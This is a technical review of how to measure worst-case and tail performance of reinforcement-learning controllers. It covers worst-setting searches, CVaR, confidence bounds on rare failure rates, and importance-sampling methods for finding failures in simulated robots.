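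In the cheetah test with two varied parameters, the starting policy's worst-case return was 1,570, at high friction and low torso mass. After one round of training at that setting, the worst case moved to an even lower torso mass, with a return of about 3,000. Testing only at the first setting would have missed the new worst case. The worst setting depends on the policy, so engineers need to repeat the search whenever they retrain.

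Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson compared two ways of searching for the worst setting. One tries every point on a grid, and the other uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tests 100 settings at a time and concentrates each new batch around the worst settings found so far. On the scale where M2TD3 scores 1, the grid version reached an average worst-case score of 2.04 over 11 tasks and the evolutionary version reached 1.88. Among the cheetah tasks, the difference in raw return was largest with two parameters, where the grid version scored 3,020 ± 70 and the evolutionary version scored 1,810 ± 870. The ± values are standard errors over ten seeds, so the evolutionary version's results varied greatly between training runs. Its search probably found the worst setting in some runs and missed it in others.

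The researchers scored both versions on the same kind of grid, so this gap comes from training, not from measurement. During a test, though, a search that misses the worst setting would make a controller look better than it is. But CMA-ES scales better than a grid. It tried 600 settings per search, whereas a grid with ten values per parameter needs 100 for two parameters and a million for six. At 30 episodes per setting, the six-parameter grid would require 30 million episodes. *ADARL* (2025) also notes that finding the worst dynamics gets much harder when the uncertainty set is continuous.

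The worst settings were sometimes inside the ranges rather than at the ends. For the starting policy on the hopper, the worst friction was 2.13 in a range from 0.1 to 3.0, so testing only the two extremes would have missed it. The published values also fit a grid that stops one step short of the top of each range. For the humanoid, the range of torso mass extends to 16, but the heaviest torso listed is 14.41. In six of ten training runs the search ended there, and a heavier torso might have been worse.

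IWOCS's lead over M2TD3 also comes partly from its different base algorithm, SAC. On the hopper with two varied parameters, SAC trained only at the normal settings had a worst-case mean of about 1,400. M2TD3, which trains specifically for the worst case, had 533, and the grid version of IWOCS had 3,358.

### What Robust-Gymnasium records

Robust-Gymnasium, the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, covers more than 60 tasks and many kinds of disturbance. In one kind of disturbance, a language model receives the robot's state and reward and sends back a falsified observation. This lowered a standard method's returns on the Ant task more than random noise did.

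Gu and colleagues test a variety of disturbances, but they mostly plot average episode reward during training, usually with three to five seeds. They mention CVaR and worst-case performance as other possible metrics but do not use them in their main results. They plot a safety cost only for tasks with safety limits, and those curves do not show the failure rate or the worst episode either. Their listed settings mostly use ten test episodes. A controller that fails in 2% of episodes would fail at least once in only 18% of such tests.

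### Are worst-case scores too pessimistic?

Many researchers object that worst-case scores reward overly cautious controllers. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent. It points to milder alternatives, such as averaging over all or a chosen fraction of the uncertainty set.

An overly cautious controller could have a high worst-case return without doing the task. In the hopper task, the robot earns one point for each step it stays upright, so a hopper that stood still for 1,000 steps at every setting would have a worst-case mean of about 1,000. M2TD3's worst-case mean on this task in the 2024 benchmark was only 274, which means that its policies usually fell early at the worst setting.

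There is also evidence that training against too strong an opponent lowers worst-case performance. Tanabe and colleagues compared two methods with the same base algorithm on the cheetah. One assumes that friction stays fixed during each episode, and the other assumes the worst friction at every step. When they tested both with fixed friction, the worst-case mean was 2,240 for the first method and −130 for the second. The second did worse because it was trained for friction that changes within an episode, which the tests did not include.

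Robust training sometimes lowers average return, but not always. On the cheetah in the 2024 benchmark, M2TD3's average return is about a third lower than that of domain randomisation, with no gain in the worst case. On Ant, its average is about a quarter lower, but its worst-case mean rises from almost nothing to 2,323, which may well justify the loss. Curi and colleagues found that policies trained with their robust method often did better than non-robust ones even without an adversary. The worst-case mean also doesn't necessarily favour caution, since it ranks A above B.

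The stronger objection is that the result depends on an arbitrary range. In the 2024 benchmark, the hopper's torso mass varies from 0.1 to 3.0, but its normal value is 3.53, so the grid never includes the robot as designed. One of Ant's front legs normally has a mass of 0.04 but can be as heavy as 3.0, 75 times as much. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson suspect that masses and friction close to zero make Ant's movements chaotic, which would disrupt training. The range can also change the ranking of methods. On the cheetah with one varied parameter, M2TD3 and domain randomisation have nearly equal worst-case means (3,140 and 3,190). In a version that Tanabe and colleagues label "small", apparently because the range is narrower, domain randomisation clearly leads, 6,760 to 5,270.

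This is a good reason to distrust many published worst-case scores, but engineers can fix the problem by measuring how much a quantity varies and testing that range. Examples from Tanabe and colleagues include mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing errors, and an arm that ages so slowly that its dynamics hardly change within an episode. On a tokamak, operators could record how much the delay in a sensor signal varies and use that as the range.

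Uncertainty sets can also come from data. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) learns them from recorded runs and calculates a level of performance that the policy will reach with a stated probability. The calculated bounds on performance depend on how the set is built. For one simulated aircraft problem, they are 0.63 and 0.92 with the simplest kind of set and 0.77 and 0.84 with the tightest. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) says that early sets based on simple intervals represented the real errors of simulators poorly.

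Measured ranges do not remove all of the pessimism, because a grid includes combinations in which every quantity is unfavourable at once. Three independent quantities are all in their worst 5% in only one case out of 8,000. For a laboratory that meets new conditions every day, an average weighted by probability may be more useful. For a manufacturer, the worst-case mean has a practical meaning that the average lacks, because a customer whose robot has an unusually heavy arm will have that arm in every episode, however well other customers' robots perform.

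## What does CVaR add, and what can it miss?

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, such as the worst 5%. It is a compromise between the worst-case mean, which still averages over every episode at a setting, and the worst episode, which depends on a single run. When α is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest return that can occur.

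### Definitions for returns and costs

CVaR comes from finance, where it grew out of an older measure called value at risk (VaR). For returns, VaR is the cut-off that separates the worst fraction α of episodes from the rest, and CVaR is the average over that worst fraction:

VaR_α(R) = the smallest z for which P(R ≤ z) ≥ α

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR_u(R) du, for u from 0 to α

When outcomes are costs, higher is worse, so VaR is the cost that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed, and CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, where one episode in ten costs 100 and the rest cost nothing, the CVaR at α = 10% is 100.

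VaR alone is of little use for rare failures. Controller A fails in at most 2% of episodes, so its VaR at α = 5% is 1,000 at all three levels of perturbation, the same as for a controller that never fails. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, also notes that the VaR of two risks combined can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of needing a repair that costs 1,000. Each has a VaR of 0 at α = 5%, but the chance that at least one needs a repair is 7.8%, so the pair has a VaR of 1,000. The CVaR of two risks combined never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs.

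Papers use opposite conventions for α. Tetteh and Fleming write 0.1 for the worst 10% of episodes. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999) uses 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 for the worst 10%, 5% and 1%. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) still uses this second convention. Someone who takes 0.9 to mean the worst 90% will calculate something close to the mean. For controller A at the middle level, the result would be 989 instead of 900.

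Another common mistake is to calculate CVaR by averaging all returns at or below VaR, which fails when many episodes have the same return. At α = 5%, A's VaR is 1,000 and no episode scores more than that, so the average includes every episode and equals the plain mean of 990. Averaging only the returns strictly below VaR gives 0, because only the failures are left. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) corrects the formula by subtracting the surplus episodes at the cut-off, which gives 800, the same as the integral above.

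### Choosing α for controller A

If A fails less often than α, its worst fraction α of episodes contains all the failures, which score 0, topped up with successes, which score 1,000. Its CVaR is therefore

CVaR_α = 1,000 × (α − p) / α = 1,000 × (1 − p/α)

If A's failure rate is at least α, the tail contains only failures and A's CVaR is 0. B scores 970 in every episode, so its CVaR is 970 for any α.

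| A's failure rate | Mean | CVaR, α = 5% | CVaR, α = 1% | CVaR, α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low level) | 999 | 980 | 900 | 0 |
| 1% (middle level) | 990 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% (high level) | 980 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes in the tail, out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 1 |

With α at 5%, B is clearly ahead at the middle and high levels, but A still leads 980 to 970 at the lowest. A's tail of 50 episodes there contains one failure and 49 perfect scores, so its average is still high.

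B overtakes A once p/α exceeds 3%, that is, once α is less than about 33 times the failure rate. This margin is wide only because B gives up just 30 points per episode. If it gave up 300, α would have to be less than 3.3 times the failure rate. An operator who doesn't know in advance how many points a cautious controller will give up should set α near or below the failure probability that worries him. A CVaR at 5%, for example, is too coarse for an operator who cannot accept one disruption in 1,000 shots.

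### How few episodes are left

To estimate CVaR from a test with n returns, the researcher averages the lowest αn. If αn is not a whole number, the last return included gets only partial weight. Tetteh and Fleming, for instance, run each trained policy for 100 episodes and average the ten worst.

Episodes outside the tail only help to locate the cut-off. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore gives the effective sample size as the tail fraction α times the number of episodes n. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves an upper bound on the estimation error that shrinks as αn grows, so halving α requires twice as many episodes to keep the bound the same.

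A test of 30 episodes, which is typical of published sweeps, leaves 1.5 episodes in the tail at α = 5%. For controller A at the high level, the true CVaR is 600, but the estimate will be 1,000 in 55% of such tests, 333 in another 33%, and 0 in the rest.

These estimates average 657, so they are also too optimistic. The reason is visible in another formula for CVaR, which Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced for losses. For returns it is

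CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − E[max(η − R, 0)] / α }

For any fixed η, a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the expression in braces. Picking an extreme from several estimates causes a bias, as with the worst-case mean, but here the bias is upwards, so small tests tend to make CVaR look better than it is.

With α at 0.1%, a test needs 10,000 episodes to have ten in the tail. When α is this small, it is usually simpler to count the failures and put a confidence bound on their rate.

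### CVaR as protection against a wrong simulator

CVaR is also the lowest mean return that an opponent could produce by changing how likely each episode is, within a limit:

CVaR_α(R) = min over weights w of E[w × R], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

This is called the dual form of CVaR. With α at 5%, the opponent may make any episode up to 20 times as likely, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. In a test of 100 episodes, each episode normally has a probability of 1%. The opponent does the most damage by raising the five worst to 20% each and cutting the other 95 to zero, which makes the mean return equal to the average of the five worst.

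For controller A, the opponent makes failure 20 times as common, raising it from 1% of episodes to 20%. A's mean return is then 800, which is its CVaR at the middle level. So if the simulator underestimates A's failure rate by a factor of 20 or less, and is otherwise right, A's mean return on the real machine will be at least 800.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) applies this to the simulator's individual time steps. The opponent multiplies the probability of each state transition by a factor it chooses, but the product of these factors along any possible episode may not exceed 1/α. The paper proves that the worst expected cost under this limit equals the CVaR. The opponent can reach the limit at one critical moment or gradually over several steps, but it cannot make the worst happen at every step.

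A model error that acts at every step, such as a wrong mass or friction coefficient, can easily exceed the budget. A factor of 20 spread evenly over 1,000 steps allows each transition to become only 0.3% more likely. If the error makes an unfavourable transition 1% more likely at every step, a run of 1,000 unfavourable transitions becomes about 21,000 times as likely.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, note that reweighting only affects events with a probability above zero. If a simulator always has a dry floor, CVaR doesn't measure performance on a wet one at any α. If the simulator instead draws a new friction value for each episode, the CVaR at 5% covers conditions where the slipperiest floors are up to 20 times as common as in the simulator, but it still doesn't cover floors outside the simulated friction range.

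Some experimental evidence suggests that the protection extends beyond what the theorem covers. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) trained policies on artificially generated episodes, steering the generator towards low returns to maximise CVaR. When they changed the physics parameters of simulated robots, these policies did better than those from existing robust methods. That is a good reason to try CVaR in training, but a sweep is still needed to find out how a particular policy performs under a particular change.

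### Whole episodes or single steps

The CVaR discussed so far is calculated from the return of a whole episode and is called *static* CVaR. Dynamic CVaR, also called nested or iterated CVaR, applies the same operation at every time step, working backwards from the end. Rigter gives a two-step example in which a good or a bad transition is equally likely at each step, so there are four equally likely runs. The two worst runs have total costs of 4 and 2, so static CVaR at α = 50% is their average, 3. Dynamic CVaR uses only the worse half of the transitions at each step, which gives 4.

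Step-by-step CVaR can become extremely pessimistic over many steps. Suppose a controller loses one point with probability one half at each of 1,000 steps. It loses 500 points on average, and the worst 5% of episodes lose about 533. The step-by-step CVaR at 5% is a loss of 1,000, as if the controller lost a point at every step. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, describe a choice in which step-by-step CVaR at 10% leads to accepting a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. Chow and colleagues point out that step-by-step risk corresponds to an uncertainty set in which the worst can happen at every step.

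For a single rare catastrophe, the difference is much smaller and can reverse. If A's 2% risk of failure is spread evenly over 1,000 steps and a failed episode scores 0, the step-by-step CVaR at 5% is about 668, compared with 600 for the whole episode.

The step-by-step version keeps plans consistent. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, the plan with the better CVaR at the start (0.7 against 0) includes a later gamble. By the time the gamble is due, it has the worse CVaR (−2 against 0), so a decision-maker who recalculates will abandon the plan. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) adds that the step-by-step version is better at keeping a program out of catastrophic states, while the whole-episode version gives more weight to overall performance.

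Whole-episode CVaR is the practical choice for reporting test results because it needs only a list of returns, whereas the step-by-step version needs the probabilities of what can happen next in every state.

### Three things to take the tail of

In 2019, Chan and colleagues at Google proposed CVaR as a standard measure for reinforcement learning in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They applied it to three kinds of variation. Within a training run, they averaged the largest drops in performance between consecutive evaluations and, separately, the largest drops below the best performance so far. Across training runs, they averaged the final scores of the worst runs. For a finished policy, they averaged the scores of its worst episodes.

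For an operator who has installed a controller, only the finished policy's worst episodes matter, unless the controller keeps learning on the real equipment. Then drops in performance during training matter too.

Chan and colleagues tested five training methods on simulated movement tasks, with 30 training runs per method and task, and ran each finished policy for 30 episodes. The two methods with the best median performance, SAC and TD3, did relatively poorly on both measures of the finished policies' reliability, CVaR and the spread of returns. Choosing a method by median performance would therefore have meant choosing less reliable policies. But Chan and colleagues reported rankings, which do not show how large the differences were, and very few of a policy's 30 episodes fall in the tail that CVaR averages.

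*Beyond Expected Return* (2023) recommends a different measure for finished policies, the lower confidence bound, which is usually the mean minus a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of one, controller A scores 967, 891 and 840 at the three levels, so B ranks first at all of them. However, an occasional unusually good episode can also lower the score. Rigter makes this objection to penalising variance in general. The result can get worse even when every outcome improves, which never happens with CVaR.

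### Training for a better tail

Researchers also use CVaR as a training goal, which is harder than measuring it. The standard approach runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst fraction α. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, explain that this wastes most of the data and ignores successful episodes. Learning can also stop altogether if every episode in the tail has the same return, as when more than a fraction α of the batch scores 0, because the calculation then gives no direction for improvement. Luo and Delage add a term based on VaR, which lets the program learn from all the episodes.

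Tetteh and Fleming point out that the training program typically estimates the tail of future costs from a given state, with later costs discounted. Researchers have to calculate the CVaR of complete, undiscounted episodes separately, after training, and a paper that uses CVaR in training may not include that calculation.

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, did both for a four-legged robot. They trained policies to maximise mean return while keeping CVaR above a rising threshold, with α set to 5, 10, 25, 50 or 75%. For comparison, they trained others with PPO, a standard method that ignores the tail. They trained the policies in simulation on flat ground, with some sensor noise and small variations in the joints. Each setting had ten policies, trained from different seeds, which they tested in eight changed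 environments.

Which policy did best depended on the test condition. The 5% policies had nearly twice the mean return and CVaR of the PPO policies when the velocity readings had slowly drifting noise, or when commands to the joints were delayed by 0.05 seconds. Low values of α also did best on rough ground and under random pushes. The 25% policies did best when friction varied and when old sensor readings replaced new ones. PPO did best when the joint gains varied widely and on a 20-degree incline, which Zeng and Dixit describe as the conditions closest to training.

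In the four environments where low α did best, the mean and the CVaR improved together, so a plot of mean return would have led to the same choice. Zeng and Dixit also reset the simulated robots every 100 time steps, which is two seconds at the real robot's command rate, so a fall could reduce the total reward only slightly.

They then ran three of the policies on a real Unitree Go2 robot on flat ground, a ramp, and artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath. On the grass, a trial succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds.

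| Surface | α = 5% | α = 25% | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat: reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Ramp: success | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Ramp: reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Grass: success | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Grass: reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

On the grass, the 5% policy had the highest success rate and the lowest reward. It was too cautious for the ramp, where it took short steps and often failed to reach the top. PPO was faster but lost its balance when a foot hit something unexpected.

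Zeng and Dixit also had a program try the three policies in turn and choose the one with the highest average reward. On flat ground and on the ramp, it found that policy within about two minutes. On grass, it ruled out the 5% policy, which was the most likely to stay upright, and divided its choices between the other two. They acknowledge that the program selects by the training reward and ignores the risk of falling. Training for the tail helps little if the final policy is then chosen by its mean reward.

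The hardware numbers are only approximate. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy and surface, but success rates of 55, 70 and 85% are impossible with 15 trials, though possible with 20. Even with 20, two equally reliable policies would differ by as much as they did on the grass (85% against 55%) about 8% of the time by chance. The gap on the ramp (70% against 30%) is more convincing, because it would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

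### A tail measured in reward

CVaR is an average of returns, so the effect of a failure on it depends on the return the reward function assigns to that failure. If A's failures come late and still score 900, its CVaR at 5% is 998, 980 and 960 at the three levels. A then ranks above B at the middle level as well, although it fails as often as before.

Choosing α also sets a penalty for each failure, even if an engineer switched from the mean to CVaR to avoid choosing one. When A's failures score 0 and are rarer than α, its CVaR equals its mean return with a penalty of 1,000/α − 1,000 points per failure. At α = 5% the penalty is 19,000 points, which is below the 29,000 needed to put B ahead at the low level. At α = 1% it is 99,000.

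CVaR also does not give the failure rate. At the middle level, A disrupts the plasma once in 100 shots and has a mean of 990 and a CVaR at 5% of 800. A controller that never fails, but tracks its target less well in every twentieth shot and scores 800 instead of 1,000, has the same mean and CVaR.

CVaR can provide an upper bound on the failure rate. Zeng and Dixit note that if the CVaR is above some threshold, returns at or below that threshold occur in at most a fraction α of episodes. Since A's failures score 0 and its CVaR is 800, it fails in at most 5% of episodes. No episode can score more than 1,000, so a tail that averages 800 can be at most one-fifth failures, which lowers the bound to 1%. These bounds hold for the true CVaR, but may not hold when calculated from an estimate. In 74% of tests with 30 episodes, A's estimated CVaR at this level is 1,000, which gives an upper bound of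 zero.

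## How many episodes does it take to measure a rare failure?

Controller B never fails, but an engineer who has watched only 30 episodes cannot know that. A controller that fails in 5% of episodes also has about a one-in-five chance of completing 30 episodes without a failure. But the engineer can calculate which failure rates would make 30 episodes without a failure unlikely.

### When no episode fails

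If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n rule appears because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 operations without a complication.

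For 30 episodes without a failure, the exact 95% upper bound is 9.5%, so B's perfect record at any one level of perturbation is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in ten. The 95% means that bounds calculated this way are at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of tests.

Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 episodes without a failure, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. On a tokamak that runs, say, 20 shots a day, these would take 15 days and about 1,500 days of operation, respectively.

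A controller has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing such a test. The chance of getting through 299 episodes without a failure is 22% for a controller that fails in 0.5% of episodes, and 74% for one that fails in 0.1%.

Uesato and colleagues consider a self-driving car that must crash no more than once per 100 million miles. If the car drives 100 million miles without a crash, we can be only 63% confident that it meets this limit. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 300 million crash-free miles.

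### When some episodes fail

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the calculation to tests with k failures. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur in only 5% of tests:

Σ (n choose j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to k

With k = 0 this is the zero-failure bound. For other values of k, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet can compute.

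| Failures seen | Bound after 30 episodes | Bound after 300 episodes | Episodes needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 14.9% | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 19.5% | 2.08% | 628 |
| 3 | 23.9% | 2.56% | 773 |

Many researchers instead use the normal approximation, which gives the interval p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate. If no episode fails, p̂ is zero and the interval has zero width, as if the test had proved that the controller never fails. Controller A fails in 2% of episodes at the high level, but 55% of 30-episode tests contain no failure. The supposed 95% interval therefore includes the true rate in only about 45% of tests.

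Running more episodes doesn't reliably fix this. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often the interval includes a true failure rate of 0.5%. The share of tests in which it does rises to 94.5% at 591 episodes, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because about 15% of tests have exactly one failure, and at 592 episodes the interval from such a test ends just below 0.5%. For any fixed number of episodes, the share falls to zero as the true failure rate approaches zero.

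Brown and colleagues also object to the Clopper–Pearson interval, which they call wastefully conservative because it often includes the true rate more than 95% of the time. For 40 episodes or fewer, they recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. Their objection is reasonable if the interval should include the true rate 95% of the time on average, but an operator who wants a guarantee of at least 95% has more reason to accept the extra width. After 30 episodes without a failure, the two-sided Jeffreys interval ends at 8.0% and the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval at 11.6%. The Clopper–Pearson value is above the one-sided limit of 9.5% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for errors at the upper end. But Brown and colleagues found that the Jeffreys limit is too low when there are no failures, and their corrected version uses the Clopper–Pearson value.

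Comparisons of two controllers should use the same measure for both. Suppose a rival to B fails in 2 of 100 episodes. The rival's bound is 6.2% and B's is 9.5%, and most of that difference comes from B's shorter test. Comparing B's bound with the rival's observed rate of 2% would make B look far worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the 3/n rule can lead decision-makers to mix methods in this way, and that combining several such bounds makes the overall estimate increasingly pessimistic.

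### A bound on the mean return

Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar guarantee for the mean return. If returns can only lie between 0 and a, and n independent episodes average R̄, then with confidence 1 − δ

true mean ≥ R̄ − a × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For returns between 0 and 1,000, 30 episodes give a margin of 223 points at 95% confidence. B's average of 970 therefore means only that, with 95% confidence, its true mean is at least 747. Reducing the margin to 10 points, the true difference between A and B at the high level, takes about 15,000 episodes.

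The range a must cover every return that could occur, not just those in the test. B's 30 returns are all 970, but the engineer can't set the range to zero, because a failure he has not yet seen might score 0. A penalty for failure widens the range further. With a penalty of 29,000 points, returns run from −29,000 to 1,000, a range 30 times as wide. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the range, so a 10-point margin now takes about 13.5 million episodes. In the car example of Uesato and colleagues, the penalty for a crash multiplies the number of trips needed by 10¹⁶.

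Counting failures separately usually takes fewer episodes, because the count for each episode ranges only from 0 to 1, however much damage a failure does. The operator can then multiply the bound on the failure rate by the repair bill.

### Covering a whole sweep

A sweep produces one bound for each parameter value, and 95% confidence in each bound does not give 95% confidence in all of them together. Suppose a controller fails in 10% of episodes at every one of 1,000 settings. With 30 episodes per setting, about 42 settings will show no failures by chance, and at each of them the upper bound of 9.5% will be below the true rate. Restricting the controller to those 42 settings would leave its failure rate at 10%.

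The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the K settings. The chance that at least one bound is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances of being wrong, so bounds at confidence 1 − 0.05/K are all correct at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the results at different settings depend on each other, for example because they share the same random starting positions. If a setting has no failures in n episodes, the upper bound on its failure probability is 1 − (0.05/K)^(1/n).

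| Settings | Bound at each after 30 clean episodes | Clean episodes per setting for a 1% bound | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 299 | 299 |
| 3 | 12.8% | 408 | 1,224 |
| 10 | 16.2% | 528 | 5,280 |
| 100 | 22.4% | 757 | 75,700 |
| 1,000 | 28.1% | 986 | 986,000 |

Correcting for a thousand settings takes only 3.3 times as many episodes per setting as testing a single one, but the total is large because there are so many settings. Tanabe and colleagues' grid of 1,000 combinations, with 30 episodes at each, would give an upper bound of 28.1% on each combination's failure rate even if no episode failed. Pooling the same 30,000 failure-free episodes would give an upper bound just below 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate averaged over the grid.

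An engineer who only wants to accept or reject the controller as a whole can skip the Bonferroni correction. If he decides beforehand to accept it only when no episode fails at any setting, a controller that fails in more than 9.5% of episodes at even one setting has less than a 5% chance of passing. He needs the correction if he wants to state a separate bound for each setting or pick out the settings where the controller performs well.

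*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and aerial robots, adds up error probabilities in the same way for a policy that is still learning. Its safety guarantee holds across K policy updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ. If δ is 0.1%, this lower bound is 95% for 50 updates and 50% for 500.

### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues showed how to find rare failures with far fewer episodes. In their humanoid task, each episode began in one of about 60 million standing poses, and the humanoid failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. They also tested a car in a racing simulator, using a new randomly generated track for each episode and counting any collision with a wall as a failure.

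Uesato and colleagues set out to predict which starting poses or tracks are dangerous. A predictor has to learn from examples of failures, and the finished humanoid policy failed only once in about 110,000 episodes. They therefore used existing records from the training run, when the policy was weaker and fell more often, so they didn't need to run new episodes. They trained a neural network on the last 200,000 of these episodes to estimate the probability of a fall from the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions.

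To search for a failure, the program drew 10,000 random poses, ran one episode from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. For driving, it drew 1,000 tracks at a time. Across five trained policies per task, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid and from 1,000 to 5 for driving. For the humanoid, the expected time dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

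Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which repeats the starts that led to failures during training, beginning with the latest. For the humanoid, it took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a fall. For one of the five policies, none of those starts caused a fall any more, although the policy still fell from others.

### Correcting for the choice of hard cases

A test that concentrates on dangerous starts greatly overstates the failure rate unless the researcher corrects for the selection. *Importance sampling* does this by weighting each episode by the probability of its start in normal operation divided by the probability of that start in the test.

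Suppose 1% of starting poses are hard, and the controller falls in one in 100 episodes that start from these but never falls from an easy pose. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. An ordinary test of 10,000 episodes contains one fall on average, and often none. If half of the test episodes start from hard poses instead, the test contains about 50 falls. Each fall is weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so 50 falls count as one. The estimate is still about 1 in 10,000, but it is much more precise.

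The estimate is unbiased as long as every start that can lead to a failure has some chance of being selected. Uesato and colleagues selected starts in proportion to their normal probability times the square root of the predicted risk. Getting within a factor of three of the true failure rate in 95% of attempts then took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for driving. These reductions, about 34-fold and 15-fold, are much smaller than those for the search, because a search can stop at one failure while an estimate has to account for every kind.

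The study also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different stages of one training run. After 500,000 ordinary test episodes, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so those 36 could not be ranked against each other. The weighted tests identified a version at least three times as reliable as the one chosen by ordinary testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

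The method assumes that weak and strong policies fail in related ways. The predictor can overestimate the finished policy's overall failure rate by a factor of 1,000 without harm, as long as it ranks the starts correctly. But training might remove the kind of failure that the predictor learned from and leave a different kind.

Suppose the controller in the example also falls from one easy pose in 10,000, and the predictor misses this. The true failure rate is then about 2 in 10,000. The test includes only 5,000 easy starts, so in 61% of tests none of them leads to a fall, and the estimate is about half the true rate. Each fall from an easy pose has a weight of 1.98 and adds nearly 2 in 10,000 to the estimate. The estimates are correct on average, but most of them are too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running an ordinary test alongside the weighted one and using the ordinary test's result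 if it includes at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes, but it doesn't help if the predictor misses a kind of failure that is also too rare for the ordinary test.

### Newer methods

In Uesato and colleagues' 2018 method, the tester chooses only how an episode begins. A real controller also meets disturbances during the episode, such as gusts or sensor errors, and a separate disturbance at every time step adds up to hundreds of numbers per episode. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer trained a neural network to choose each disturbance based on the system's current state. For a simulated F-16 that has to pull out of a dive, the network chooses six sensor errors at each of 200 steps. The training requires a continuous measure of how close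 each run came to failure, which the 2018 method did not need.

Delecki and colleagues tested four systems with failure rates between 2 and 7 in 100,000, using 50,000 runs per estimate and repeating each estimate ten times. On all four, their method had a smaller average error than ordinary testing and two older importance-sampling methods.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Average error, ordinary test | Average error, new method |
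|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 9% |

The reference rates come from 10 million ordinary runs, and the pendulum failed in only about 196 of them. Its reference rate is uncertain by about 7%, so this comparison can't show an average error much lower than 6%. The pendulum and car controllers follow hand-written rules, so the results don't directly show how well the method works on learned policies.

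An older method in the same comparison learned to push the pendulum in only one direction, so it found falls to one side and missed falls to the other. As a result, its estimates were on average 54% too low. They varied little between repeats, so checking their consistency would not have revealed the error.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied a learned risk predictor to learned policies, including one for a simulated Go2 robot dog on bumpy ground. The robot dog's original policy failed in an estimated 3.58 of every 10,000 runs. Failures included falls, hard collisions and getting stuck. An ordinary test of 120,000 runs would have produced about 43 failures, but the weighted test produced at least 681.

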